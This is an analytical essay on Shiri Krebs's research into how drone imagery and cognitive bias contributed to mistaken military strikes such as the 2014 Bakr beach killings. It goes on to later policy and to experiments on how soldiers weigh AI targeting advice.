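On 16 July 2014 Israeli forces had intelligence that Hamas operatives would meet at a compound in Gaza's harbour. The day before, they had attacked a container there they suspected held ammunition. At about 4 p.m. drone operators saw several figures run into the compound towards the container. The team classified them as Hamas operatives and fired a missile, killing one. The others ran onto the public beach.

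The operators radioed that they weren't sure where the compound ended and that firing at the beach might endanger civilians. Apparently nobody answered. A second missile killed three more. The dead were Ismail, Ahed and Zakaria Bakr, all 10, and Mohammed Bakr, 11. Four other children were injured. The team had counted only three or four figures, so it had probably missed the injured children.

Israel has not released the investigation file, and Krebs relies mainly on the state's defence of the decision in court. The state said the forces believed a fence and a guarded gate kept civilians out of the compound. It also cited a Hamas raid on a base at Zikim as a reason to expect another attack. (Krebs dates the raid to 7 August, but it must have happened earlier if it influenced a decision made on 16 July.) A naval intelligence officer recalled "a feeling we hit adults". The state pointed out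 that the figures had moved swiftly, but Krebs notes that children also run on beaches. She suspects confirmation, availability and representativeness biases.

A poor image could explain much of the error without any bias. A military expert who reviewed the video for the state found it very difficult to tell that the figures were children. Those involved in the strike still couldn't tell when they watched it again, knowing that the victims were children. Krebs reasonably discounts their account because they had their own conduct to defend. But if children and adults look alike on the screen, the video isn't evidence for either, and the belief that these were adults must have come from the earlier intelligence. Relying on that intelligence isn't a bias in itself, but it was a mistake to treat an uninformative picture as confirmation. Krebs warns that images can have hidden limits of this kind.

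She uses the case to show three ways in which images affect decisions under the IHL rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions.

The team used the video both to identify the figures as fighters and to rule out the presence of civilians. It therefore concluded that the attack would cause no civilian harm. One misreading of the video undermined the judgments on both distinction and proportionality.

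The precautions attackers can feasibly take to verify a target depend on their equipment. Michael Schmitt, a scholar of international humanitarian law, has argued that forces with better technology may therefore have to take more care. In the Bakr case, Israel's military lawyers treated the drone check as a central precaution. The Attorney General's office accepted that people on the ground could easily see that the people targeted were children, but judged the decision to strike based on the aerial view available to the person who approved it.

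Krebs asks why the military relied on a tool that couldn't distinguish children from adults, but she doesn't show that it had anyone on the ground who could have looked. Her point about the fence is stronger, because the forces could have used the drone already overhead to check whether the fence and gate existed, and apparently did not.

No rule of IHL specifies how sure attackers must be before they act on a reasonable belief. The drone operators had doubts about civilians outside the picture but remained confident that the figures in it were fighters. Krebs argues that images can raise confidence in this way even when they don't settle the central question.

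The military closed the case without charges in June 2015, and the Attorney General dismissed an appeal in 2019. The Supreme Court rejected a petition in April 2022 after examining secret intelligence in closed session, as in the detention cases.

Krebs also criticises a 2019 "cognitive framework" by Schmitt and Michael Schauss, which uses mathematical formulas to describe how uncertainty should affect targeting decisions. She objects that it assumes a rational decision-maker who can weigh the evidence correctly, and wants it to include cognitive and human-technical biases. To use invented figures, suppose a commander must be 90% sure before attacking, and feels 90% sure after watching a video. If people who feel that sure are right only 70% of the time, the commander will follow the rule and still attack too readily. But Krebs doesn't estimate the real gap, so it's unclear how anyone would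 adjust the formulas. Schmitt and Schauss meant to start a discussion about uncertainty, and her objection mostly extends their model rather than refuting it.

### What four failures can show

Krebs searched military reports and media coverage of errors from 2002 to 2022. She chose the two most recent cases from each of the two countries that had released enough information. She concedes that the evidence is anecdotal, that she knew how each attack had ended, and that a sample of errors leaves out the causes of successful decisions.

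That last limit is the most serious. Analysts who correctly suspect a car also interpret its movements in light of earlier intelligence, so without a comparison with correct decisions, nobody can tell whether the biases Krebs describes are more common in mistaken strikes. The four cases also cannot show whether attackers with video make more mistakes than attackers without it.

Kabul was the only case in which the investigators themselves blamed a cognitive bias. Krebs inferred the biases in the other three from documents that armed forces or their lawyers wrote, often to justify a decision. These writers had an interest in presenting a death as an honest misreading rather than recklessness. Krebs warned in her 2022 blog post that the military could use confirmation bias to excuse errors as well as explain them.

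In Kabul, earlier intelligence determined how people read the video, which Krebs calls confirmation bias. In the Al-Samouni case, the video seems to have outweighed other information, which she calls salience. Both explanations are plausible, but a model that includes both can fit almost any mistake. The cases do establish, more narrowly, that people can watch a target for hours, or check it with a drone specifically to protect civilians, and become confident in something false.

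### Five recommendations and the Pentagon's plan

Krebs makes five recommendations to armed forces:

1. Make the limits of images clear to users, including blind spots and what the sensor can't detect.
2. Tell decision-makers when analysts disagree about what an image shows.
3. Compare images with other sources as a matter of routine, and make non-visual information harder to overlook.
4. Train decision-makers to recognise the technical limits of aerial visuals, their dehumanising effects and the biases they can trigger.
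5. Investigate how people and technology worked together after an attack, especially where the harm differed from what the attackers expected.

The advice to compare sources has the most support, since the incident commanders in the 2009 experiment failed to compare them. Passing on doubts might have helped in the Bakr case if someone had waited for an answer to the operators' question. The evidence for training is weaker, because Krebs cites no trial in which it reduced targeting errors.

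The US government had already adopted similar ideas. One of the 11 objectives in the Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan*, published in August 2022, is to reduce mistaken identification of targets, including by addressing confirmation bias. To that end, commands were to train staff about bias before deployment and set up red teams, independent groups that challenge the prevailing interpretation. The military was also to review the training of imagery analysts. Krebs cites this review as official recognition that aerial visuals and bias may be linked, though the plan describes the review's purpose more simply, as identifying civilians more accurately. The plan drew mainly on nine earlier studies by the RAND Corporation and military bodies, so the overlap is not evidence that Krebs influenced it.

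The plan has since stalled. The department's inspector general, DoD OIG (2026), found that the department had made progress by February 2025 but had not fully implemented any of the 11 objectives by the end of September 2025. The Army had opened a red team school in 2023, then stopped paying for its instructors. The inspector general rated the objective on misidentification and bias "at risk" and warned that the department might not be complying with the civilian casualty policy that federal law requires. The department's policy chief rejected the inspector general's call for a plan to ensure compliance.

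Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked senior commanders in early 2025 about cutting the programme, and all of them objected, according to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). Central Command warned that cuts would increase the risk of misidentifying targets. Staff numbers still fell from just under 200 to about two dozen, and Central Command's from 16 to one. Turse (2026) reported in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the department also scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work.

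On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, a US strike hit a school in Minab. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that Iranian health officials counted more than 165 dead. According to early accounts of the US investigation, the cause was outdated intelligence, not a misread image. Senators asked whether the staff cuts had contributed, but nobody has shown that they did.

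In April 2026 the policy chief proposed restarting the programme with 70 full-time staff, and the same commanders supported the idea. WNMU-FM reported in *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (2026) that the Pentagon was still considering a partial restoration at the end of August. Allam and Rose (2026) reported in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* that the United States sent no delegation when a group it had co-founded met at NATO headquarters in September to discuss protecting civilians.

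## Prediction and AI in targeting: Krebs's arguments and later experiments

The drone teams in Kabul and Gaza had to work out what they were seeing. Armed forces and security agencies also use software to predict what a person will do or how many civilians an attack will kill. Krebs wrote about these predictions in 2021 and 2022, using legal and critical argument. Other researchers have since run experiments on how soldiers respond to advice from AI.

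### Predictions in counterterrorism

Krebs made her case in a 2021 book chapter, *Predictive Technologies and Opaque Epistemology in Counter-Terrorism Decision-Making*, and a short essay the same year. "Opaque epistemology" roughly means a way of producing knowledge that the people relying on it can't inspect. Her idea of predictive technology is broad. AVERT's *Counterterrorism & Predictive Technologies with Dr. Shiri Krebs*, a notice for a talk on the subject, lists surveillance, drone and satellite images, big data analytics and automated algorithms.

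In the essay, Krebs argues that predictive technology, like drone images, has hidden gaps in its data, which users fill with their own expectations. She adds that if an attack turns out to be a mistake, investigators may blame the technology, so that nobody is held accountable. She compares the figures on the screen to avatars that replace real people, who have no effective way to refute what the system shows about them.

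Krebs's examples are the Mosul, Kunduz and Al-Samouni attacks, and she does not describe an algorithm making a forecast in any of them. These cases are indirect evidence about prediction, because a drone image shows something that is there now, while a forecast concerns something that may never happen. In March 2021 Australia added A$115 million to the A$40 million it had already invested in a combat drone with an AI targeting system. Krebs connects the earlier cases to such weapons by recommending past war room failures as one place to start learning how to use them.

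Her claim about blame is also open to question. The US military did take action against individuals after Kunduz. Criminal charges usually require intent or recklessness, so prosecutors might have charged nobody even if the crew had misread a paper map. Krebs takes some account of this by proposing "organisational responsibility" for erroneous decisions, which would make the institution answerable when no individual has committed a crime.

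The essay's argument extends fairly easily to risk scores, which it doesn't discuss. According to the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research institute in The Hague, Germany's federal police introduced a tool called RADAR-iTE in 2017 to assess the risk that particular people would commit Islamist violence. A high rating can lead to wiretapping, electronic monitoring or preventive detention. An error in the data would be hard to see in the final rating, and a mistaken detention would be as hard to expose as in the Israeli cases.

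The best reply to Krebs is that officials without software also make predictions, deciding whom to watch from hunches and informants that may be no easier to inspect. Chatham House (2019), a British policy institute, argued that predictive AI might reduce both human bias and intrusion into most people's lives, and that using it in counterterrorism was not inherently wrong. Krebs accepts that the technology holds promise, so the disagreement is partly about safeguards. But she does not compare error rates with and without it, and the case for restricting it depends on that comparison.

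Secrecy makes it hard for anyone outside government to make the comparison. In *Predicting Enemies* (Deeks 2018), the legal scholar Ashley Deeks called this a "double black box" because outsiders already struggle to oversee military operations, and the algorithms' predictions are often hard to explain. Deeks wanted armed forces to disclose how, when and on what legal basis they use such algorithms.

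### The percentage in *Eye in the Sky*

In *Drone-Cinema, Data Practices, and the Narrative of IHL*, Krebs (2022) approached prediction through a single film, the 2015 British thriller *Eye in the Sky*. She chose it because experts on IHL liked it. The International Committee of the Red Cross listed it among ten must-see films and series about IHL, and the military ethicist Deane-Peter Baker, who later worked on an experiment with AI labels, also praised it. Krebs uses this praise as evidence of what experts take for granted about "data practices", the routine collection, classification and analysis of data for targeting. She doesn't claim that the film matters in itself.

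In the film, British and American officers watch members of the armed group Al-Shabaab in a Nairobi house preparing a suicide bombing. Software predicts that the bombing would kill 80 people. A missile strike on the house would stop it, but a nine-year-old girl, Alia, is nearby, and the estimated chance of killing her is 45–65%. Colonel Powell needs a figure below 50% to get approval. She presses a sergeant to move the aiming point and revise the calculation until he offers 45%. The first strike injures Alia and a second kills her.

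The film invites viewers to condemn Powell for manipulating the number. Krebs objects that this makes the original estimate look like an objective fact, when people and software had produced both figures and both were speculative. It also reduces the officers' duty to protect Alia to a duty to lower her estimated risk of death, and it obscures their other options. They could have cancelled the strike, attacked the group on the road or consulted the Kenyan government, and a Kenyan team was ready to arrest the suspects.

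Krebs borrows the term "proto-jurisdiction" from the legal scholar Fleur Johns for the power officials exercise when they gather and classify data, before anyone makes a formal legal decision. In the film this power belongs to the British and Americans. They interpret the law and debate Alia's life, while Kenyans appear as terrorists, possible victims or people who carry out orders. A Kenyan agent risks his life to get a camera close to the house, and no one includes his death in the risk calculation. Krebs concludes that the film presents the view of countries that own drones and helps persuade their public that IHL limits violence, although IHL also legitimises it.

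One film is weak evidence of what a profession assumes. Reviewers may have admired *Eye in the Sky* because it shows how easily a determined officer can change a casualty estimate. Powell tells the sergeant that "your calculation can only be speculation", so viewers can see the uncertainty. Krebs plausibly reads the line as Powell's excuse, but a viewer could also take it as a warning about the whole procedure. Interviews with military lawyers, like those she conducted for her detention study, would have been a better test of what they believe.

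She also gives too little weight to the difference between the two estimates. Suppose officers use the same method for 100 strikes and estimate a 45% chance each time that a bystander will die. The method works if bystanders die in about 45 of the strikes, but not if they die in 80. Nobody can run that check on figures that officers have adjusted to get under a limit. Alia's death proves little by itself, because an event with a 45% chance happens often. But Krebs is right that comparing Powell's figure with the original matters less than comparing predictions with outcomes, which the officers in the film show no interest in doing.

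### AI decision-support systems and the legal case for concern

An AI decision-support system analyses data and recommends targets or actions, but a person formally makes the decision. Israel has used two such systems, Gospel and Lavender, in Gaza. The United States used its Maven Smart System in the 2026 war with Iran. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes an earlier comparison in which an American unit of 20 people using Maven performed about as well as an Iraq war targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff.

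Krebs's Deakin profile lists "AI-based military technologies" among her research interests, but her 2021 and 2022 arguments predate the reported use of the AI systems Lavender and Maven in Gaza and Iran. Applying those arguments to either system therefore goes beyond what she wrote.

Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, examine Israel's reported use of such systems since October 2023 and argue that the software now helps to identify, select and nominate targets. By the time an officer makes the formal decision, its output may already have determined much of what matters under IHL. Dorsey and Bo worry that speed, system errors and cognitive bias will leave the officer little chance to take proper precautions. Governments and lawyers have concentrated on autonomous weapons and tended to regard decision support as harmless because a person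 still decides.

*AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) applies this reasoning to the strike on the school in Minab. Analysts had reportedly known for years that parts of the US target database were out of date. A former intelligence analyst said in a documentary that records went unreviewed, even though the rules required staff to recheck fully developed targets every three to five years. Woodcock and Dorsey argue that AI turned these old errors into attacks faster and left people less time to catch them. They defend "friction", the delays in which someone might doubt a target and check it.

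Minab is good evidence of the danger of stale data, and it fits Krebs's point that a screen doesn't show what is missing or wrong in the information behind it. It is weaker evidence about deference to AI, because the database was wrong before any AI system used it. An officer with a paper list and plenty of time might have approved the same target. More time might have saved the school, but only if someone had used it to look for a recent photograph.

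Woodcock and Dorsey also warn that faster targeting could weaken the law. If every commander approves targets within minutes, a quick check may come to seem reasonable, and a slower one may no longer seem feasible. Dorsey makes a related argument about proportionality in *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026), warning that relying too much on computational models could displace judgment about the particular situation. Krebs makes a similar criticism of the percentage in *Eye in the Sky*.

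### Three experiments on AI advice

Much of this legal argument assumes that people defer to machines. Researchers have also found the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even when it is good. This can be just as dangerous as automation bias. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the result.

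In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point took a test in which they judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds they had ten trials, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most trials, they then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could keep or change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong. Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 members of the public in nine countries, aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had taken the same test in 2022.

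The main results come from the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against a visual guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%, counting trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the rates estimated with a statistical model were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public did so in 45.1%, and conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. These figures look inflated. The AI was right in about half the trials, so 44.4% of all trials would mean that cadets rejected almost nine-tenths of the correct advice. But the cadets had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, so correct advice would usually have matched their first answer. The researchers defined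 following the advice as switching to it, and they seem to have counted people whose first answer already matched the advice as rejecting it.

The lower rate of automation bias among cadets is more convincing, but its cause is uncertain. Kahn and colleagues suggest military education and training with AI as causes. The cadets were also all at an American academy, and they took the test three years later, when AI tools were far more familiar. Cadets changed their answers about as often for a human analyst (6.1%) as for an algorithm (6.5%), so they showed no special trust in machines. Testing made more difference, as cadets switched in 8.5% of trials when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when testing was still under way.

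In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross studied a decision much closer to a real attack. They built a detailed replica of an AI system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, which the security specialist Bruce Schneier reprinted in *AI for Military Support* (2026), they found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when expected civilian harm was high. Features that explained the AI's recommendation reduced the aversion.

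Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that participants in the experiment were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI system. More detailed information removed the difference. The team found no evidence of automation bias in this setting, though Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

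This is the most relevant evidence against the assumption that soldiers will rubber-stamp an AI's targets, but it only compares how they respond to two sources. To use invented figures, if soldiers approved 90% of strikes recommended by intelligence officers and 80% of those recommended by AI, they would show algorithm aversion and still approve far too many bad targets. A smaller gap is not always an improvement either. An explanation can help a soldier spot a weak recommendation, but it can also make that recommendation more persuasive. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that simplistic or very demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust. Krebs's advice to tell users what a sensor can't detect is different because it gives them reasons for doubt.

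In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested software that labels objects in a video. Participants played a gunner protecting colleagues and decided whether to shoot a person who appeared on screen. The right decision was to shoot if the person produced a gun and to hold fire if the person produced a camera or phone. Labels were correct, incorrect or absent. In 2024, 54 Australian trainee officers watched clear footage and another 27 watched a darker, blurred version.

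The labels had no significant effect in either round, and the object the person was holding mattered more. The table gives the researchers' estimates of how often participants decided correctly when the label was wrong.

| Object in the person's hands | Clear footage | Blurred footage |
|---|---|---|
| Rifle | 94% | 87% |
| Camera with an unusual shape | 32% | 20% |
| Handheld gun | 92% | 96% |
| Phone | 86% | 74% |

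Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that participants tended to hesitate before shooting. The results for clips of a person holding a camera suggest the opposite, because the wrong decision in those clips was to shoot. By these estimates, about two thirds of participants with clear footage would have shot the person. Participants remained overwhelmingly confident when they were wrong, and were more confident with blurred footage than with clear.

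These findings support Krebs's account of drone images better than they support fears about AI labels. Like the officers who mistook firewood for rocket-propelled grenades, participants saw an unfamiliar object where they expected a weapon and felt sure of their judgment. The experiment doesn't identify which bias was responsible, and no group made the decision without video.

The finding on labels is less secure. With blurred footage and the rifle, an estimated 87% of decisions were right with a wrong label and 70% with no label. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and it would be strange if wrong labels helped people that much, so 27 participants were probably too few to measure the effect well. Many participants also said they stopped trusting the labels after noticing a mistake. Real operators may not find out that a label was wrong until after an attack, if at all.

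### Deference, misreading and wartime pressure

The West Point and Israeli experiments test whether people accept an algorithm's advice. The analysts in Kabul misread a video, so algorithm aversion doesn't contradict Krebs's explanation of that strike. The Israeli results are harder to reconcile with an idea she finds in the film *Eye in the Sky*, that officers treat an algorithm as a higher authority. But she was describing the film and the experts who praised it, and had not studied how officers use such software.

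None of the three experiments tests her claim that technology lets people escape blame. The Australian Army Research Centre has published a similar concern that soldiers who can blame a machine will take less care to prevent mistakes. An experiment to test this would need participants who expected to be held accountable for their decisions.

Simulated choices may also differ from choices in war. The Australian clips lasted about 20 seconds, and some participants felt no urgency. Participants weren't tired, and their colleagues weren't in danger. Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports that US forces attacked about 5,000 targets in the first 96 hours of a recent operation, or roughly one every 70 seconds. This suggests a pace that the experiments didn't reproduce, although many teams work at once, so each could spend longer than that on a target. Pressure could make people defer more, but it could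 also make them reject good advice, as the Vincennes crew did.

Commanders' orders matter as well as operators' psychology. Early reports suggested that Israeli operators had only seconds to review Lavender's recommendations. Kahn and colleagues, citing a 2024 investigation by *The Washington Post*, think this was probably wrong and that the system was used according to the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If commanders set that level too low, even a sceptical operator who follows the rules may approve bad targets. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment doesn't cover this risk.

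Shereshevsky is more worried about the number of targets than about deference. IHL permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and armed forces have often held back only because they couldn't find or strike everything. A human team might identify 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system could produce 50 in a day. Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany argue that this could lead to much greater destruction without violating IHL. The argument is theoretical, and Shereshevsky leaves open whether armies in a bitter urban war would destroy much less without AI.

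As one response, Shereshevsky and Shany consider presuming that an AI-assisted strike is unlawful if civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. Krebs's analysis of the film *Eye in the Sky* suggests a problem with this, because Colonel Powell also faces a fixed limit and meets it by changing the estimate. A threshold would restrain commanders only if someone independent produced the estimates and compared them with the number of people who died.
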